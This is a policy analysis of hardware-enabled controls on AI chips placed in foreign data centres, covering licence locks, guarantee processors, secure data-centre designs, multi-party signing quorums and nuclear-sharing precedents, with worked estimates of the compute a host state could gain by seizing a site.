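Petrie proposes building thousands of security blocks into each chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors and controls a small piece of essential logic. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat the blocks one at a time to recover the chip's full power.

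The length of the licence determines how much computing a host could do with seized chips. If the host seizes *N* chips just after the owner has renewed every licence, and each chip can perform *r* operations a second for the *T* seconds the licence lasts, the host gets at most *N* × *r* × *T* operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that developers often use for training. The table shows the result for a site with 100,000 H100s, next to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

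| Length of licence | Most operations after a seizure | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3.6 × 10²³ | 4 per cent |
| One day | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 86 per cent |
| One week | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6 times |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 78 times |

Real training runs fall well short of a chip's top speed, so these are upper limits. Even so, a three-month licence could leave the host enough computation to train a powerful model before the chips stopped. Daily licences would come close to preventing that, but then a one-day failure at the key holder's headquarters could stop every customer's work at the site.

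Operating licences for AI chips are still only a proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three included offline licensing, and four included kill switches, which let somebody disable chips remotely. Seven included on-site inspectors, so inspections were more common than either kind of lock.

A weaker form could come sooner, because the H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers could adapt them to enforce a limit set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest route but the least secure, because the counters were designed for finding faults and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. It might suit a cloud company that cooperates with its regulator, but a host that had seized the data centre would probably find a way around it.

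### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

In a report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more general device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would enclose the AI chip, its memory and a smaller second processor in a tamper-proof case. This second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all the data and instructions that pass in either direction.

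The guarantee processor could combine several locks. It could produce attestations, check licences and location, and encrypt weights so that only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt them. It could also enforce rules that a simple licence can't express, such as requiring a safety test during any training run above a certain size. Depending on the arrangement, either the chip's owner alone or a quorum of states could set those rules.

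The enclosure would have sensors that detect attempts to open it. If they were triggered, the device would erase its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign reports, so it could no longer pass as a trustworthy chip. The device could also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which would permanently disable it. The designers would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

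Remote control would come from the firmware instead. The guarantee processor could require an update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. This works like a licence, but each update can also fix security flaws or change the rules. The same report describes a gentler option for a host that fears being cut off. A developer could give another state permanent access to a model on particular devices, while the hardware stopped that state from copying the weights or removing the safeguards.

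Ansari judges that a lock in one sealed case is easier to harden physically than one spread across thousands of exposed blocks on the chip. But the case creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through the guarantee processor. Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for cooperative companies now and developing enclosed processors for cases that need more assurance.

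Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, although early devices might have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. They want the design to be open source so that every state relying on the device could inspect it, and they want all parties to be able to monitor the supply chain. The owner and the host would both need these checks. A host that could not examine the guarantee processor could not rule out a hidden switch.

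In April 2026 Ansari graded on-chip metering, including the flexHEG version, as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would then take four years to spread widely. If development started at the end of 2026, the hardware would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

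### Securing the whole building

An alternative is to design the entire data centre to protect the weights. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), by the American research institute RAND, describes a facility that runs finished models and could withstand the most capable state attackers. RAND calls this standard Security Level 5.

The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and controls how data move between them. Some of the links are data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only. An attacker who broke into the sending part could not use such a link to pull information out of the receiving part. The designers would also prove mathematically that the most important components and protocols do what they should. To keep those proofs manageable, they would leave out every feature the facility does not need.

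RAND says that builders could construct such a centre today with proven technology, so its components are more mature than those of flexHEG. The complete facility still needs detailed design and prototyping, which RAND recommends that interested parties begin. The centre would be restrictive to use, with limited connections, fixed software and tightly controlled entry. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

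Restricted entry is the hardest of these conditions to guarantee on foreign soil, because the host state can send in its police. The owner could try to keep the building under its own guards, as American squadrons guard the bombs at Büchel, but a determined host could overpower them. Limiting connections to prevent theft also leaves the owner fewer ways to check on the site or withdraw its permission. A secure centre abroad would probably still need locks inside the hardware that disable it unless permission is renewed from outside.

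### Physical access, old chips and weak signatures

All of these locks are weaker against a state that has the chips in its own laboratories. Confidential computing is designed to guard against dishonest administrators and intruders, who attack mainly through software. A state can spend months opening a chip, probing its wiring and interfering with its power supply. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, treat resistance to such attacks as an open research problem.

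Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that shows clear signs of interference, like the seals and cameras that international nuclear inspectors use, rather than for absolute tamper-proofing. This standard suits an agreement whose members allow inspections, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement has a reason to avoid being caught. It is of little use in an open seizure, when the owner already knows what has happened and needs the lock to hold.

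Millions of chips without such locks are also already in use. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier chips. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even if every new chip had a lock, a host that lost access to its hosted compute could still look for older chips on the open market. Koopmanschap and Barten mention devices outside the chip that might monitor older hardware, but they leave open whether these could cover every case.

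The locks also share a mathematical weakness. Attestations, licences, firmware updates and replies to location checks all rely on digital signatures, which someone could forge if a better algorithm or a large quantum computer let them work out the secret key from the public one. A mathematical discovery can't remove the limit on wrong guesses that protects a bomb's code lock.

Petrie's security blocks use a common signature method based on elliptic curves, because its circuits are small, and they hold the public key in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This stops a host from replacing the key with its own, but it also stops the owner from replacing the key if the method fails. Someone who learned to forge the signatures could issue valid licences for every chip with the same key, and the owner's only remedy would be to build new chips.

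A guarantee processor could switch to a stronger signature method through a firmware update, but it would check that the update was genuine using the old method. The owner would have to switch before anyone broke the old method, because an attacker who could forge signatures could also send false updates.

Chips stay in service for years, so a manufacturer designing a lock now has good reason to start with post-quantum signatures, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. These are much longer than elliptic-curve signatures and harder to fit into thousands of tiny blocks, which is an argument for putting the lock in a single guarantee processor.

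## Who would hold the keys, and how many holders must agree?

Anyone who can sign a valid licence controls the lock on a chip. If one government has the only signing key, it alone decides whether a data centre abroad works. Engineers could instead design the lock to require several signatures, but governments would then have to agree on who signs and how many signatures are enough.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for applying nuclear sharing, or a dual-key arrangement like the one for Britain's Thor missiles, to AI data centres. The closest match is a passage in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which suggests that several parties could vote on or veto large uses of compute and cites permissive action links as a precedent. An appendix compares compute to uranium, since both are expensive to produce and easy to grade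 by quality, but that comparison is about who may obtain a raw material, while nuclear sharing is about a finished weapon on another country's land.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls the general idea of shared control "shareable execution control". Its simplest example is a program that runs only after several users have entered their passwords. In another example, two research institutes, Alpha and Beta, each let the other control part of how they use a new technology, so that neither has to fear the other's recklessness.

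Policy researchers still treat the control of American data centres abroad as an open question. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) asks which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. Brookings promises policy options over the following nine months, but the paper does not propose a dual-key arrangement.

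### Counting the signatures

An m-of-n quorum requires at least m of n key holders to agree before something can happen. Key holders can mistakenly consent to a request they should have refused, which allows misuse, or refuse one they should have granted, which blocks legitimate work.

Suppose each holder wrongly consents to 2 per cent of illegitimate requests and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of legitimate ones, and that the holders err independently. Under a two-of-two rule, misuse requires both to err, which happens 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 per cent of the time. But either holder can block legitimate work, so the rule blocks 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75 per cent of it. A one-of-two rule has the opposite strengths. Under a two-of-three rule, misuse requires exactly two holders to err, or all three:

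3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12 per cent

The same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives the share of legitimate requests that the rule blocks.

| Rule | Illegitimate requests that succeed | Legitimate requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 5% |
| One-of-two | 3.96% | 0.25% |
| Two-of-two | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| Two-of-three | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| Three-of-three | 0.0008% | 14.26% |
| Three-of-five | 0.008% | 0.12% |

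A two-of-three rule is better than a single holder on both counts, and a three-of-five rule is better still. Blockage matters more for chips than for bombs because a chip on daily licences needs permission 365 times a year. At these rates, a two-of-two rule would stop a data centre on about 36 days a year, unless the holders corrected their mistakes within the day. A two-of-three rule would stop it on fewer than three.

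The quorum for renewing a licence also determines how many holders it takes to cut off the chips. If m of n must sign, the chips stop when n − m + 1 refuse. With three holders, one refusal is enough if all three must sign, but all three must refuse if only one signature is needed.

A chip can enforce a quorum by storing every holder's public key and counting the valid signatures on a licence, so no single person or office can unlock it. A decryption key for model weights is harder to divide, because the hardware needs the whole key at the moment of use. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a solution in 1979. For a two-of-three rule, the secret is the value at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, the secret is 7, and the three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and reveal the 7, but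 infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the secret. The points should be combined only inside protected hardware, because anyone who combines them elsewhere has the complete key.

### Why holders fail together

The errors of real key holders are correlated. Allied governments share intelligence, so one false report can mislead all of them. If their offices use the same software, one flaw could let an intruder sign for every government. A state that depends on a larger ally for its defence will tend to sign whatever the ally signs.

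Even a small overlap in the holders' errors would let many more illegitimate requests through. Suppose one in ten of each holder's errors came from a cause that affected every holder at once. The share of illegitimate requests that succeed would rise from 0.04 to about 0.23 per cent under a two-of-two rule, and from 0.12 to about 0.30 per cent under two-of-three. Adding more holders of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared errors, 0.2 per cent of requests, would succeed under any quorum. A group of holders is safer if its members have different suppliers, sources of information and allies.

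Security rules for individual companies address a small version of this problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for Security Level 5, requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on model weights or the keys that protect them, and one must be a custodian from a designated class. The guidance for this rule advises companies to rotate these duties to reduce the risk of collusion, and warns that a two-person rule can be dangerous when safety depends on an immediate response.

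Governments also refuse for reasons unrelated to error. France withheld consent for American warheads in 1959 to obtain concessions on other matters. A holder that has learned it can trade its consent for concessions may refuse more than 5 per cent of the time, and will probably do so when the others most need its agreement.

If the owner and host were in dispute, the host would sign every request and the owner would sign none, so the outcome would depend on how many signatures were required. The chips would stop under a two-of-two rule and keep running under one-of-two. Under two-of-three, the third holder would decide alone, and the error rates would return to those of a single key, 2 and 5 per cent. The choice of third holder is therefore more important than it appears from the arithmetic.

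### Two inspectors with a veto each

The most detailed rules for joint approval are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty sets limits based on the number of operations a developer uses to train a model.

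| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from special exemptions |

For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the ban starts at 10²³ operations.

In the middle band, a government would first report the run to the treaty's technical body, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. The inspectors on site would check that the code used only approved techniques, and either could withhold approval or demand changes. The technical body could later order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

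This is a two-of-two rule between rivals. It should make joint mistakes rare, but it would probably block a lot of legitimate work. Scher and colleagues accept that drawback because they consider an over-cautious halt much less dangerous than a mistaken approval.

The draft requires the two inspectors' written approval before training starts, but the chips would run without it. An inspector would resemble the American custodian beside an allied alert aircraft in 1960, whose consent the rules required but who had little means of enforcing a refusal. The danger is larger at big sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would do it in less than two minutes and would reach the level at which training is banned outright in under three hours. The treaty's members would have to rely on monitoring to detect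 the violation, and then on sanctions or stronger measures. Scher and colleagues want members to develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips, which would make an inspector's refusal harder to ignore.

The draft would also concentrate chips to make them easier to monitor. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that it had declared to the technical body. It would register the chips and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any of them would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a member could not hide chips by reporting them broken. If a member had too many sites to monitor, the body could tell it to merge them.

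An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Each member could also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could immediately tighten or loosen certain limits, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so a deadlock would restore the old limit.

Host states get little from this arrangement. If an American company wanted to do a mid-sized training run in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirati government would have to submit the code and data and admit both sets of inspectors. It could refuse the run, as any host can, but an Emirati inspector would have no vote on whether the run went ahead. Scher and colleagues expect the council to add states with significant power or leverage over AI. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not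 yet exist.

### Different quorums for different acts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a sealed guarantee processor that would sit beside each AI chip. This processor could enforce a quorum, so governments would not need to post an inspector at every site.

Aarne and Petrie's simplest scheme is a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute by refusing to renew its operating licences. A narrower version would apply only to new kinds of training run or to much larger deployments of existing models, though it would be harder to build. They see the veto as a bargaining tool that a state falling behind could use to press the leaders to slow down or share their technology, and they do not expect governments to use it regularly.

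One proposal sets out a more complete system for rules that the chips enforce automatically, such as a requirement for a safety test during a large training run. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would have their public keys written into each device when it is assembled. Smaller states could share one key and vote as a group. The number of signatures required would depend on the action being approved.

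| Act | Signatures needed | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rules | All approvers | Any one approver |
| Extend the current rules | For example, a majority | Any two, if there are three approvers |
| Renew an operating licence | Any one of several major states | All of those states together |
| Run small or permanently approved jobs | None | Nobody |

Requiring unanimity for new rules stops one group of states from writing rules that harm another. But it also lets the approver least worried about a danger decide how strict the rules can be, and a larger group takes longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie also consider a k-of-n vote, in which a state can block a change alone only if it has more than n − k votes. If seven votes out of ten are enough to pass a change, a state needs four to block it. The others might outvote a major state with fewer votes and slow down the type of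 chip it mainly uses, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

Because the rules would expire regularly, one approver could refuse to sign anything until the others gave in to its demands. If it had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, it could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose letting part of the group extend the existing rules while negotiations continue.

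It is difficult to choose how many approvers must sign. If one signature is enough, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in a hidden data centre. If an extension needs two of three signatures, any two approvers could threaten to withhold theirs unless the third meets their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips report which version they are running, and keeping each approver's signing key inside a device that numbers every signature so that it cannot produce two conflicting approvals. They leave the details to further research.

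Operating licences follow the opposite principle. If any one of several major states can renew a licence, a user's chips stop only if all those states refuse. A data centre in Poland, for example, could keep running with a licence from Washington, Paris or London. For a host that fears a cut-off, this is the most valuable provision in the scheme. But the owner could no longer stop the chips alone after a seizure, and one sympathetic or deceived government could keep them running.

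Under the fallback guarantee, a chip whose other permissions had all run out could return to a permanent set of basic rules instead of stopping completely. These might allow any computation on a small cluster with limited network connections, along with certain jobs that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a model they had judged safe. A hospital's existing AI system could keep running during a dispute, but training a powerful new model would not be possible. Aarne and Petrie compare these rules to a bill of rights. They warn that the guarantee would be technically very hard to build into early devices, and they expect that major states would still refuse to be shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

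If two blocs of states distrust each other's factories, each could make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and shut down if their outputs disagreed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be useless without a matching flaw in the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device if they believed the two blocs would not collude.

### Giving the veto to chip-producing states

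Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes multiparty control through a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The states that produce the most advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that met common safety standards. An international AI agency would help write the standards and check compliance. Belfield argues that the agreement would need the active participation of only a small group, since only a few states and companies dominate the supply chain.

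In the third of the plan's four phases, producers would have to build control features into the chips. One is remote enforcement, which works much like an operating licence. Another is multiparty control, in which the chips for an advanced training run would start only after every party had cryptographically approved the job. Belfield likens this to distributing a veto. The main purpose of multiparty control in the plan is to discourage smuggling, because a diverted chip would be much less useful without the approvals.

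Belfield's description leaves open who the parties would be. If they were the producing states, a host in the Gulf would get chips that other governments could refuse to start, but would have no say over anyone else's chips. Belfield expects the agreement to be criticised, as many states criticise the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for unfairly dividing countries into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers who might resent the limits.

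Multiparty control of training runs is also far from ready. Ansari finds no working prototype and lists unanswered questions about who should sign and what happens when a signatory does not respond. The second question is partly technical, since a refusal and a lost connection both leave the lock without a signature.

Other proposals would require permission to use a model after it has been trained. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a regulator or treaty body holds the decryption key for a model's trained weights, possibly divided among several parties. Refusing permission at that point would not save the cost of training, but the key holders could examine the finished model before deciding.

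*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the board of a single American project to build very advanced AI could use simple majorities for decisions that are less risky and easy to reverse, and larger majorities for those that may be permanent. The same principle would suit hosted compute. A low quorum is reasonable for renewing a daily licence, because the key holders can refuse the next one. Sending unencrypted weights to a host is permanent, so nearly all the holders should have to agree to it.

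### One key in the present deals

The agreements under which American companies are now building abroad include none of these quorums. In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced deals for large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the two countries' projects differ considerably in how much operational control the United States keeps, how clearly the agreements set out who governs the site, and how much authority the host retains. The terms are negotiated case by case, with no standard model like the agreements behind the nuclear bases.

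The host may run the building and still depend on one foreign supplier. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the chips, leading models and cloud systems remain American in origin or under American control even where local companies build and operate the facility. The local operator can choose how to configure an AI system and who may use it, but cannot replace the underlying technology.

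Washington used this position in June 2026. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the London defence research institute RUSI, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the AI company Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was an export-control order to an American company, and no ally had to sign it.

The host already has a veto, because it can cut off the power or send in the police. According to Brookings, host governments may also have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. Owner and host can therefore each stop the work, much as the United States and Germany can each prevent a strike by a German aircraft. A formal two-of-two rule would add little to the host's power. The host would be able to keep the chips running against the owner's wishes only if someone other than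 the owner could also renew the licences.

### The Baruch Plan

An international body is the obvious candidate for that role because it would belong to neither the owner nor the host. Governments have tried three times to give such a body, or a jointly run force, control of nuclear material or weapons.

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or control the world's uranium and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. The advisers thought inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to work out what each national plant was secretly for. If the authority were the only legal owner of such plants, finding any other would prove a violation. Scher and colleagues use similar logic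 in proposing to ban large chip clusters outside declared sites.

The advisers also wanted the authority's plants spread among countries, so that if a host government seized those on its territory, its rivals would have a clear warning and plants of their own. This protection did not depend on locks. It would carry over to data centres, although it conflicts with the wish to put chips in as few places as possible.

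Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing stocks before setting up any detailed system of control. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

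The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its secret bomb programme while the United States still had its weapons. The Soviets also had good reason to doubt that the authority would be neutral, since the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations in 1946. The United States was unwilling to give up its bombs in exchange for a promise. A body that held the keys to AI compute would face the same difficulty, because the United States has most of the chips and would have to hand over control before it could be sure others were complying.

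### The Multilateral Force

The Multilateral Force was a smaller idea, limited to allies. American officials first suggested it in 1960, and by 1963 it had become a plan for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris nuclear missiles. The participating allies would share ownership and costs. Each ship would have a crew from at least three countries so that no single nation could take it. Basing the missiles at sea also avoided the problem of a host state.

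The mixed crews worked. For about a year and a half from mid-1964, an American destroyer sailed with sailors from seven NATO countries. It was harder to settle who could order the missiles to fire. The United States insisted on keeping a veto, though some officials hinted that this might change if Western Europe united politically. The veto meant the allies would be paying for missiles they could not use without Washington's consent, and they already needed that consent to use the bombs on their bases. But giving up the veto would have given West Germany a share in control of nuclear weapons, a prospect that alarmed Moscow, several allies and many members of Congress.

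France opposed the Multilateral Force and Britain was reluctant, and in December 1964 President Lyndon Johnson decided not to press the allies to accept it. They were instead consulted through the Nuclear Planning Group. For hosted compute, the failure is a warning against sharing ownership without sharing decisions. A Gulf government might pay for half a data centre and supply half the staff, but if the owner alone signed the licences, the host would be no safer from a cut-off.

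### The custody powers of the IAEA

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers deposit uranium and other nuclear materials in a kind of international bank, which would store and protect them and supply them for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, grew out of this proposal. Its Statute allows it to hold nuclear material and requires it to protect that material against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure". It must also avoid storing large amounts in any one country or region. The Statute also lets the agency require states to deposit surplus plutonium, which it must return promptly when they need it for permitted uses.

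The agency came to inspect nuclear material but rarely held it. Uranium proved more plentiful than people had expected in the 1950s, so few countries needed the agency to supply it. The main suppliers preferred to sell directly to their customers, which let them set their own conditions and gain influence. Between 1978 and 1982, experts from member states tried to design a system for storing surplus plutonium under the agency's control, but they could not agree on what counted as surplus or how easily a state should be able to get its plutonium back. Countries that planned to use plutonium as fuel wanted release to be nearly automatic, while others thought this would make storing it with the agency pointless. The same disagreement would arise over licences for AI chips, where a host would want automatic renewal and an owner would want the key holder to ask questions before renewing.

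The one working exception is a modest reserve of low-enriched uranium, enough to fuel a large power reactor, that the IAEA has owned since 2019 at a plant in Kazakhstan. A member state can apply for the uranium if a disruption prevents it from buying fuel on the market and it meets conditions that the agency's governing board set in advance, including compliance with inspections. Kazakhstan hosts the reserve under a formal agreement, and donors including the United States, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates paid for it.

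The reserve succeeded where the larger schemes had failed partly because no state had to surrender its own uranium and no supplier lost its customers. A comparable body for AI would hold the third key in a two-of-three rule. The owner and the host would normally sign the licences, and the body would sign only when one of them refused, under conditions both had accepted beforehand. But it would have to act much faster than a fuel bank. A reactor can run for a year or more between refuellings, while with daily chip licences the body would have less than a day to decide whether a government had seized the site or an owner was abusing its position.

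## Would a lock stop a host state from seizing or misusing the compute?

If the chips needed a new operating licence from their owner every day, the owner could make a seized data centre useless within about a day by withholding it, provided nobody could break the lock. But a lock on the chips would not protect model weights that the host had already copied, and it could not reliably stop the host from running forbidden work while its licences were valid. Nuclear bombs raise neither problem, because nobody can copy a bomb and it has no everyday use.

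### How a chip differs from a bomb

A host that seized a data centre would almost always find the chips unlocked and running, because they earn money only while they compute. A bomb, by contrast, stays locked unless there is a war.

Unlike a bomb, which either works or does not, a data centre holds thousands of chips, and the host could run some and sell others. This also limits the damage if the locks fail on only some chips. One unlocked bomb could destroy a city, but unlocking 1,000 of 100,000 seized chips would give the host only one per cent of their computing power.

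Companies own most AI chips, and they have no military units to post abroad to guard them. A company might also hesitate to disable a site, because it has local staff, contracts and customers in the host state, and its shareholders would lose heavily if the dispute were later resolved.

Chips also lose their value much faster than a B61 bomb, which can stay in service for decades. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a seized site with one per cent of the world's capacity would have 0.3 per cent a year later and less than 0.1 per cent after two years.

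Model weights do not wear out, and a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive the size of a phone. Unlike the owner of a stolen bomb, who can hope to get it back, the owner of copied weights can never be sure of having recovered every copy.

### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Some specialists think these differences make nuclear policy a poor guide to AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) made that argument against proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a fuller case. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology used mainly for commercial purposes, and that many advanced models are at least partly open for anyone to download and modify.

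According to the commentary, AI also has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. Chips come closest, but they can be smuggled, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Finally, even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's standing, while AI's value increases gradually as its performance improves. The commentary favors building on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

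Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers the point about supply by arguing that training the most advanced models takes huge, expensive and visible sites, which very few companies can equip. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies.

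Outsiders can find and measure the big sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data to map 96 of the largest, 76 of them in operation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By contrast, researchers still disagree about whether there are any American nuclear bombs at Lakenheath.

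Chips are harder to track before they reach a large site. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The critics are right that chips leak, as is Belfield that a large data centre is hard to hide. An owner of hosted compute already knows where the building is, so smuggling matters to it mainly if someone removes the chips from the site.

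Belfield's argument also depends on AI progress continuing to require more computing power. He says the argument would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed that, and there is new evidence that algorithms are improving fast. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, says these include models that advanced the state of the art.

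The next day, the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. If strong models need fewer chips, smaller sites that nobody monitors become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. He guessed that one of them took about 3 × 10²⁶, and that reproducing it with late-2026 methods would still take about 10²⁶.

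Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for instance by supplying precise terms or showing that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. One of those works, by Jeffrey Ding, found that countries need a great deal of mutual trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because each side risks exposing its secrets. Ding draws lessons from this for proposals such as permissive action links (coded locks) for AI.

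Most of this dispute is about whether a group of states could keep AI from spreading. Nuclear sharing addresses the narrower problem of how an owner keeps control of something it has chosen to place on an ally's land. AI has no equivalent of plutonium, but this does little to weaken the comparison. The value of compute comes in degrees, which even strengthens the case for a lock on chips, since a lock that fails on a few of them is still worth having.

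### What a seized site could train

A seized site with 100,000 H100s, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations for each day left on its licences. It would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days.

Those figures rest on three assumptions. The first is that the chips use low-precision arithmetic, in which each number takes up eight bits. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an H100's top speed in that format as 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The second is that the chips average half that speed. The same estimate assumes 40 per cent for real training, and Scher and colleagues assume 50. The third is that the host keeps the site's internal network intact and loses no time to it. Developers also use 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about half as fast, so the times in the table below would all roughly double.

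Scher and colleagues give the two smallest operation counts, and McCandlish gives the ceiling for Claude. Epoch AI estimated the count for xAI's Grok 4 run, which it listed as the largest known before GPT-6 Astra. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Developers count operations at different precisions, so the comparison is rough.

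| Model | Released | Operations to train | Time on 100,000 seized H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 11 hours |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 14 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 days |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 12 days |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 58 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Nearly 10²⁷ | Nearly 4 months |

An hourly licence would leave the host less than a tenth of the computation needed to train DeepSeek-R1. A daily licence would leave it enough to train DeepSeek-R1 twice, and a weekly one enough to train GPT-4 almost three times. Neither would be nearly enough to train GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips in the first stage of training alone, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026).

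The host would find it hard to use all of this time. It would have to erase the servers, install its own software and start a training run before the licences expired, which is nearly impossible in a day without preparation. It would also need people who know how to train a model well. Anthropic's low totals reflect years of work on its algorithms, and a government that seized the building would not gain that knowledge.

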